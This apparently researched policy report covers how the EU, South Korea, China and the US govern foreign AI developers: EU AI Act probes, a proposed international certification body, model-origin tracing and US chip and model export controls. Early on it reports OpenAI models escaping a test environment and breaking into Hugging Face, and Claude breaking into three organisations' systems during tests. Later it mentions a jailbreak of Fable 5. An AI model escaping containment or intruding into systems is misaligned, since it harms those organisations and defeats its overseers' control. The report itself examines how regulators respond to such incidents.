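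Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese developer received or answered a request.

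The hardest cases so far involve American companies that signed the code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

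Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The EU's new powers were about to take effect, which may have encouraged them to tell the Commission more promptly than OpenAI told Australia. But the comparison is weak, because OpenAI seems to have found the Medicare breach only in a later review.

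The AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and what the companies had changed since. It received the replies on 24 November. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though its spokesperson confirmed only the requests. By early December it had not fined any model provider.

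Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission's best answer is in its guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with the main training run and count later versions by the same developer as the same model. If an early version of a model now sold in Europe breaks out of a test, the provider may have failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risks. The argument is much weaker for a model the provider never releases.

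Staffing also limits the AI Office, whose safety unit had only about 40 people in the autumn, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Draft rules would give the office more time by letting each of six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. But ten years is a long time in this industry, and a fine that late would do little about the original danger.

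### American, South Korean and Chinese rules

The laws of California, New York and Illinois also apply to foreign developers, but their penalties are much smaller than Europe's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while a European fine for a company with $500 million in revenue could be 15 times that. None of the three states can order a model off the market, as the Commission can.

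South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A large foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative. The size tests include worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) and an average of a million Korean users a day. The Act's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as in the American state laws. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A foreign developer that complies is therefore probably doing so to protect its reputation or its relations with the government.

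China controls entry more tightly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The authorities can block a foreign service that breaks the rules. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, since the rules require services to uphold "core socialist values".

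OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the filing rules have had little chance to change their behavior. Apple, which sells many phones there, chose a local partner, Alibaba, whose chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in phones sold in China. A strict entry rule can thus replace a foreign model with a domestic one without changing the foreign developer's conduct.

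### DeepSeek's return to South Korea

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's privacy regulator soon asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads of the app on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

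The regulator reported in April that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text users typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending that text on 10 April. It also revised its privacy policy for Korean users and let them refuse some transfers abroad. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension.

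DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, therefore changed its conduct to regain access to the South Korean market, without any agreement between the two governments. But the dispute was about privacy, and the changes placed little burden on the company. Nobody asked DeepSeek to delay a model, pay for months of testing or withhold its weights. South Koreans could also download and run its open-weight models throughout the suspension, so the regulator controlled access to the app but not to the models.

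The Italian privacy regulator sent similar questions in January 2025, but DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek cooperated with one regulator and rejected the authority of another within weeks, so regulators can't assume that a developer will be willing to comply, even when complying takes little effort.

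### The Brussels effect

A market's rules reach further when foreign companies follow them worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect and explained it in a 2020 book of that title. Companies apply EU rules worldwide when the European market is too large to abandon, the EU sets strict rules and can enforce them, the regulated activity cannot easily move, and producing separate versions would cost too much. Bradford distinguishes this from other governments copying EU law.

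Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, because training a separate one for Europe would be prohibitively expensive. It also has to protect the model's weights everywhere, because a stolen copy can be used in any country. If European law leads a company to test a model more thoroughly or guard it better, people in Kenya and Brazil benefit too.

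It is hard to show that the EU's rules have led companies to follow the same safety procedures worldwide. Many of the companies that signed the EU's code of practice had already promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, before the EU's duties applied, and California now requires frameworks too. A company that follows the same procedure everywhere may be responding to any of these, or to its own concerns.

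Other parts of a product are easy to divide by region. A company can filter answers, ask for consent or switch off a feature for users in one territory. DeepSeek, for example, adapted its terms for South Korea. That change is evidence of a regulator's market power but not of a Brussels effect, because it applied only to one country.

Companies can also delay releasing a product in a regulator's market. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, a delay Apple blamed on EU competition law. Meta went further and withheld some Llama models, and the Hunyuan licences show that a Chinese company can make the same choice. These cases show that developers can delay or withhold products, but because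 most of them concern privacy and competition law, they show less clearly how developers would respond to safety duties.

Delay and withdrawal also create problems for the regulator. European companies lose access to good tools, and their governments already worry about depending on models that another country can switch off. The Commission will therefore be reluctant to remove a leading model unless the danger is obvious. Removing it also would not protect Europeans from people who misuse it elsewhere.

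Governments have not fully copied the EU's law either. South Korea's Act has a similar structure but a higher threshold and far smaller fines. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report, the AI Act was once a model for other countries but is now a cautionary tale because of its delays and shortage of staff. On present evidence, the Brussels effect is most likely for work that a developer does once per model, such as testing and security, and unlikely for anything the developer can vary by territory.

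### Imposing one market's choices on others

The Trump administration objects that the EU uses its laws to control American companies. In 2025, it accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under competition rules in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

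The EU can reply that a government is entitled to set conditions on what companies sell to its residents, as the United States itself does, and that a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out. That is a good answer to the complaint about sovereignty, but it doesn't remove the threat of tariffs. If Washington is prepared to impose them in retaliation, the Commission has to weigh the cost to European exporters whenever it considers a large fine, so its power over American developers is smaller in practice than in law.

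The objection is stronger coming from countries with no vote in Brussels and little influence in Washington. If developers build one model to suit the EU, people everywhere get a product shaped by European choices. China could use the same argument about market access to defend its political content rules, and a developer could in theory apply those rules worldwide too.

How much this matters depends on the duty. Few people outside Europe would object to a developer checking whether its model helps to make biological weapons, because the danger crosses borders and the test doesn't burden them. They might object to the copyright duty. Under the Act, a developer is expected to respect European copyright owners' refusals to let companies train on their work, even when it trains in a country whose law allows this. Japan has a broad exception for such training, but a Japanese developer that relies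 on it must still adopt a policy on those refusals before selling in Europe. The developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Japan, so Europe's choice could determine what goes into the model that Japanese customers use.

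## How would certifying whole countries work?

The European Commission deals with foreign developers one at a time and has little power over those that do no business in Europe. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed that governments judge the developer's home country instead. A new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would certify countries that oversee civilian AI to an agreed standard, and its members would restrict AI trade with uncertified countries. This approach is called jurisdictional certification because it certifies a country's whole system of oversight rather than individual companies or models.

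The twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, borrowed the design from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. Those bodies audit countries but leave most penalties to governments.

### From minimum standards to a certificate

Countries with advanced AI industries would start by regulating their own developers and helping other governments set up similar agencies. Together they would agree on minimum standards for dangers that worry all of them, mainly threats to public safety. Each country could still be stricter, or set its own rules on matters such as privacy. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could begin without the others, because their trade restrictions would give other countries a reason to follow.

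In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would license models, companies and data centres. A developer would apply before training a frontier model and describe its method, data and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would check that the training ran on the hardware listed in the application. The company would also need a general licence, based on its security and past compliance. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models.

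The IAIO would then check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. It could also judge results, as the anti-money-laundering body does when it rates countries on 11 outcomes. A government without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. For example, a small country with one large data centre and no AI developers could pass a licensing law and leave the technical inspections to the IAIO. Its authorities would still have to punish the operator if it broke the rules.

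The authors illustrated the scheme with thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre, which they expected regulators to adjust. Both figures now look dated. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. But it would have covered DeepSeek's V3, which the EU's threshold missed. Because training methods have improved, a higher threshold would also miss more models with the abilities that worried the authors.

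A limit on the number of chips allows more computation as chips improve. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about three months to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand of the later H100s would take about a month. The original proposal noted that a limit in operations per second might work better, and later proposals mostly use one.

### Bars on imports and exports

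A certificate would have little value unless members treated uncertified countries worse. Trager and colleagues want members to bar AI products that depend on uncertified countries, but they word the test in two ways. In one passage, a product's supply chain may involve only certified countries. In another, any AI used to make the product must have been trained in a certified country. The training test is much narrower, because it would let a company in an uncertified country adapt such a model, run it on local servers and sell the result.

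Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Existing export-control groups share information about refusals so that a buyer turned away by one member can't go to another. A country would need certification to receive these exports, but certification wouldn't guarantee them. China could therefore pass every test and still not get American chips. That would give it less reason to seek certification, though its participation matters more than that of any country except the United States.

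An export ban cannot cover models that anyone can download. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

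### Enforcement as a condition of certification

Free riding can also weaken enforcement among members. A government that bars a useful foreign product annoys its own importers and risks retaliation, while every other member also benefits from the added safety. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act.

Trager and colleagues would write the trade bans into the standards. After a transition period, a country could keep its certificate only if its law banned imports of AI products from uncertified countries. A member that quietly let them in would risk losing its certificate and facing the same bans. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the standard.

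Certifying whole countries works only if the IAIO is willing to withdraw certificates. If its board consists of governments, each may hesitate to vote against an important trading partner. Published criteria and an independent audit staff would make that hesitation harder to hide.

The arrangement could unravel if a large market left. Suppose a member does 40 per cent of its foreign AI trade with the country that leaves and 60 per cent with the remaining members, and the bars stop trade in both directions. The member would lose 40 per cent of that trade by staying and 60 per cent by leaving, so it stays. If another country that accounts for 15 per cent of the trade then leaves, the member would lose 55 per cent by staying and 45 per cent by leaving. Each departure makes the next one more likely. To stop this, members could drop the condition and let each government decide whether to impose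 the bars, but the agreement would then be much weaker.

### One design tool, two models

Suppose a company in an uncertified country sells an online tool that engineers in a member state use to design pumps. The tool first runs on a model from a certified country, but the company later switches to a cheaper model trained by a local developer. Customers see the same website and nearly the same drawings.

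| What the regulator needs to know | Tool on the certified country's model | Tool on the local model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the tool runs | The model's developer can confirm this if it serves the model online, but not if the company runs a downloaded copy | The company and the local developer know, and both are abroad |
| Where the developer trained it | The certified country's licence records show this | Data-centre records in the uncertified country may show this |
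| Whether anyone has altered it | The tool company knows | The tool company and the local developer know |
| Whether the company has since switched models | Repeated tests or access to the company's servers could show this | Repeated tests or access to the company's servers could show this |
| Result if only training counts | Members admit the tool | Members bar the tool |
| Result if the whole supply chain counts | Members bar the tool | Members bar the tool |

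Under the training test, the regulator has to detect a change that the company can make by editing a few lines of code. The supply-chain test is easier to apply to this tool because it depends only on the seller's address. But it penalizes a company for its location even when the company uses a licensed model, which removes a reason for such companies to choose one.

Customs officers would see neither version, since an online tool never passes through a port. The regulator would have to act against local customers, payment services or the company's sales office. If a factory abroad used the tool to design pumps and shipped them to the member state, customs officers would see the pumps. But they could not tell from a pump which model had helped design it, so they would depend on the manufacturer's paperwork. An import ban on all goods designed with AI would be almost impossible to enforce.

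A licence for the original model may also be a poor guide to the version in the tool. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that companies further down the chain can add dangerous abilities to a model or weaken its safeguards, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The model's documentation may also become outdated, because, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, EU law does not make clear who must update it when another company alters the model without creating a legally new one.

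### Tracing a model's origin

Customs services already decide where complicated goods come from. A common rule assigns a product to the country where it was last substantially changed. WTO members must apply such rules consistently and must not use them to disrupt trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin*. Governments have no agreed equivalent for a model that one company trains, another adapts and a third runs in a different country. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists mapping AI supply chains among the field's unsolved problems.

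In *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), Cisco and the company VAIL tested whether technical evidence could help. They studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia had publicly said that it built some of them on the weights of Qwen, a model family from China's Alibaba, so the researchers knew what to expect. Cisco's method compares models' weights, while VAIL's compares their behaviour.

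Qwen models made up 12.0 per cent of Cisco's catalogue but 20.9 per cent of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotron models. In VAIL's larger catalogue, the figures were 14.9 and 28.1 per cent. Both methods therefore found signs that these American models descend from a Chinese one. But most of the closest matches were not Qwen models, and Cisco stresses that similarity does not prove descent, because unrelated models may have learned from the same data or the same teacher model. A match of this kind could justify an inspection but would be poor grounds for rejecting an individual product.

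Comparing weights also requires the model file, which the seller of an online tool doesn't have to hand over. Comparing behaviour requires only access to the tool, but the seller's own instructions and filters may disguise the underlying model.

Nemotron also shows why tracing matters to members. If the United States were certified and China were not, a strict training test would bar some products American companies built on Qwen's weights.

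Regulators can avoid much of the investigative work by making importers vouch for their products. From the 2027 model year, the United States bans internet-connected cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving. Manufacturers and importers must file a declaration of conformity every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the scheme. The rule exempts most open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own products and not shared the changes. It also exempts components from before 17 March 2026 that no company under Chinese or Russian control has since altered, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

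This is the best evidence that a country-based bar on software can work. But it covers only a few kinds of software in one expensive product, and it depends on who supplied the software, which is much easier to establish than where a developer trained a model. A similar AI rule could start with a few high-risk products and require importers to name the underlying model.

### Military work, secrets and the great powers

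Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence systems on the practical grounds that private companies lead the field and arms control is slow. But a government could place a training run under its defence ministry and so avoid the licence. If a company later sold a civilian version of that model, the product would come from a certified country even though no civilian regulator had examined the training. Members could close part of this gap by requiring a full licence before any military model, or a model derived from one, entered civilian use.

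An evaluator who studies a frontier model closely may learn how the developer trained it, and a hostile government would value that information. The proposal describes the national agency as a firewall against such leaks. American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, while the IAIO would examine the regulators.

Some secrets could still reach the IAIO when it sets standards. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold might have to fall, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method exists. One proposed safeguard is strict confidentiality, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules for intelligence from its members. A government could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though other governments would be slower to accept it.

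The firewall also keeps out information that members need. The IAIO could confirm that a country has a good law and a competent agency, yet miss that the agency has decided to be lenient with a national champion. In aviation, the United States does its own assessments of other countries' regulators in addition to the international audits. China and the United States would probably want to do the same in AI, which would bring back the fear of espionage.

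Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear energy, where the states with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them. They leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, be an independent non-profit or include both governments and private groups. None of these forms would make the US government accept a finding that its oversight was inadequate.

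The 2023 sketch assumed that the leading AI states would adopt licensing or something close to it. Neither the United States nor China requires a licence to train a frontier model, although China assesses many AI services before they reach the public. If members applied the sketch strictly today, both countries would probably start without a certificate, and the founding members would have to cut themselves off from nearly all frontier AI. A group of middle powers could therefore begin with shared standards and audits, but it could not realistically impose the compulsory bars until the United States or China had joined.

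### Whether trade law allows the bars

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning imports or favouring one member's goods over another's. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the AI bars are, on their face, compatible with these rules. They base this on exceptions for measures that protect life or health and for essential security interests, and on an agreement that favours technical rules based on international standards.

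A WTO panel would weigh how important the aim is, how much the bar contributes to it, how much the bar restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. The proposal is probably weakest on the last point, because a government could instead assess each foreign model separately, as the European Union already does.

The closest precedent, which the appendix does not discuss, is a trade dispute over shrimp. In 1996 India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American law that barred shrimp from countries without an approved programme to protect sea turtles from fishing nets. Howse (2002) explains that the WTO's Appellate Body did not object in principle to making market access depend on the exporting country's policies, but ruled against the United States because of how officials had applied the law. They had negotiated seriously with some countries but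 not others, and had demanded programmes almost identical to the American one. They had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets only because it came from the waters of an uncertified country.

The United States then agreed to certify programmes that were, in the WTO Appellate Body's words, "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. It also let in turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. It won the WTO case in October 2001, according to Business Standard's *Ban On Vessels Without Turtle Excluder Devices Allowed*.

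The IAIO's members could negotiate with every exporter and accept different laws that achieve the same result. Careful companies in uncertified countries are harder to deal with. A blanket ban would shut them out because of their governments, much as the American officials had shut out turtle-safe shrimp. If the IAIO inspected such companies directly and members then admitted their products, the ban would be easier to defend, but their governments would have less reason to seek certification. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring foreign companies could make certification less desirable. The legally safest version of the scheme would therefore put less pressure on outsiders.

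The security exception is a less certain defence than the appendix implies. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, thinks China's complaint of December 2022 against American chip controls, which has not reached a panel, could go either way. In two other cases in 2022, panels found that the United States had not shown an "emergency in international relations". Jaffe thinks the United States would have a stronger defence under a clause on goods that supply a military establishment. That clause would help to justify withholding advanced chips from China, but would hardly justify barring a tool for designing pumps.

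An online tool may also count as a service, and governments have made separate commitments on services. AI policies that affect trade in services fall under the WTO's services agreement, according to a thesis by Soprana. China relied on that agreement in June 2026, when it attacked an EU plan to identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and restrict their suppliers. It called the plan protectionism in disguise, as Kanth (2026) reported for the Third World Network. The IAIO's members could cite an international standard instead of one government's list. But the target would often be a country that had never accepted the standard, and the WTO has identified trade action against countries outside an environmental agreement as more worrying than action between countries inside it.

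A ruling might change little in practice. The Appellate Body stopped taking new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case undecided. The United States appealed both 2022 rulings. Trade law is therefore more likely to influence the design of the bars than to prevent them, and a country that objects may simply retaliate.

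### What has followed since 2023

The IAIO does not exist, and no government appears to bar AI products because the exporting country regulates AI badly. The proposal called for a global summit to set a timetable, with the structure agreed within six months. The declaration from that autumn's Bletchley summit contained no such plan.

Some parts of a system for certifying countries now exist separately. The European Commission can demand access to a foreign model, and government institutes test models together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their AI governance. For AI agents, a country reaches the top tier only if it has specific rules, limits on what agents may do, human oversight, traceable records and a regulator that has taken action. The grades rely on public searches, so they are weak evidence of a regulator's competence, and no trade depends on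 them.

Most current work on certification concerns products. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a pilot in which independent organisations check whether AI systems meet the state's objectives, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Organisations like these could do much of the inspection for a national regulator, but approving a system does not certify the country it comes from. Other industries have international networks that vouch for such assessors, but governments and industry still have to extend them to AI, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026).

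Later treaty proposals would also reward compliant countries, but mainly with access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* pairs an inspection agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country until the agency had found it compliant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow chip sales to its parties and forbid them to everyone else. It is stricter about the machines that make chips, because a country could join, build its own factories and then leave. Customs officers can count chips, so both proposals avoid the hardest task in the 2023 design, which is finding out which model designed an imported product such as a pump.

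## Can access to chips and advanced models be made a condition of taking part?

A government that controls a scarce product can impose obligations on foreigners who want to buy it. The United States can do this to a data centre operator in Malaysia that wants American chips. The European Union's power comes instead from its large market, which lets it impose obligations on foreign sellers such as OpenAI.

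Control over supply can reach developers that market rules miss, because a laboratory needs chips even if it sells nothing. But a supplier has this leverage only while buyers lack a good substitute, and it loses much of that leverage once it delivers the chips, because they keep working whatever the buyer does next. Access to a model that customers use online is easier to control, since the supplier can cut it off at any time.

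The United States shares control of the chip supply with other countries. American companies design the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using Dutch machines. American export rules cover many foreign-made chips because those chips depend on American technology. The rules still apply after a foreign company builds the chips into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

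### The country tiers of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import unlimited advanced chips. Buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and companies based in those countries wherever they operated, could expect to be refused. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American government's measure of a chip's computing power. This equals about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months at 40 per cent of their top speed.

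A country in the middle group could get up to twice the default allowance if its government gave Washington satisfactory commitments on national security. A company could apply for certification, which would give it access to more than six times its country's allowance, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). To qualify, it had to review its compliance procedures and reassess its business with embargoed countries. American and allied companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

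This policy came closer than any other American policy to offering whole countries a bargain over AI. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its stated aim as supplying buyers that accepted "safety and security mitigations". But the conditions these law firms describe concerned security: where the chips were, who could access them and whom their owner did business with. A data centre could have met all of them and still been used to train a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

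The ranking annoyed allies because it put ten EU members in the top group and left out the other 17, including Poland. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls.

In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so governments never had to decide whether extra chips were worth the commitments. The episode is good evidence that allies resent being ranked, but it is little help in judging whether the offer would have worked.

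### From sales to rentals

The older controls stayed in place after May 2025. They required a licence to send advanced chips to China, most of the Middle East, and any company with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, risked breaking American law.

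The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee for the American government, according to Pillsbury (2026). The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

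Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for the chips themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could still rent from an unrelated Malaysian or Singaporean company.

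### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced an interim final rule on rentals, which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule also formally abolishes the country tiers and the unused controls on model weights.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies from embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold.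 A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power to run models or do small experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Suppose a Malaysian company has imported several thousand H100 chips under licence and now rents them out.

| What the company does | Computing power that counts | New licence for the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 600 chips to a Chinese developer | 9.5 million TPP | Not needed |
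| Rents the developer 300 more at the same site | 14.2 million TPP | Needed |
| Supplies those 300 from a second site that shares its workload with the first | 14.2 million TPP | Needed |
| Rents 900 chips to a Singaporean company that is training a model for the Chinese developer | 14.2 million TPP | Needed |
| Rents 900 chips to a Chinese online shop, only for recommending products | None | Not needed, but the supplier must report it |
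| Rents 5,000 chips to a Malaysian company to train a model for its own use, with no safety testing | None | Not needed |

The duty still applies after the chips are delivered. If the Malaysian company later gives a Chinese customer more than the limit, it needs permission from BIS, even if another company imported the chips. A supplier must warn its customers of this and obtain records of how they check their own customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

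The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal". Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports, but they are still subject to the limit on Chinese customers. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

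BIS will judge applications for the five countries partly by how good each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, so supply will depend on the government's conduct as well as the buyer's. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department could also respond to governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. In the week before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests that American pressure had some effect, though reports of chips diverted to China had also embarrassed Malaysia.

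None of these conditions concerns whether a model is safe. The case in the last row of the table involves far more computing power than the one in the second, but the rule does not cover it because the customer is not Chinese. The rule's text, as Johnson quotes it, justifies the restrictions as necessary to stop companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models. A proposal to bar exports to countries without certified AI oversight would use the same power over suppliers for a different purpose.

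Courts may still narrow the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS is now claiming at least part of that authority without the bill.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has also cut off access to finished models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

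Anthropic said this was the only way to be sure of complying. An online service usually knows where its customers pay from but has little reason to record their nationality, and foreign staff at an American company may share a single account with their colleagues. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to determine their users' nationality.

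The government said little publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its release, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic accepted that someone probably would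 in time, but argued that recalling a model over a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. The government published no reasons, so nobody outside could check. A jailbreak is a legitimate safety concern, yet the order did not require Anthropic to fix one. It sorted users by nationality, although an American criminal could use the same technique. It also gave a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Singapore no way to regain access.

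Four days later, at the G7 summit in France, delegates discussed such a route with American officials, chiefly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A limited number of "trusted partners" would be exempt from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The European Union wanted access to Mythos so that it could study the model's safety risks. Experts feared that Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in computer code, could make attacks on banks more dangerous. No European bank had access to it at the time.

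Access then returned in part, before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5 to the public.

The phrase "trusted partner" remained after the order. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a programme that gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them, and reports confusion about it outside the administration. The government does not appear to have published criteria for joining, so a foreign company that wanted to qualify would not know whether to improve its security, test the models more carefully or drop a Chinese supplier. If applicants knew what they had to do, early access could be a strong incentive for safety, because a hospital or bank can use the time to fix its own weaknesses before attackers get the same model.

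### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

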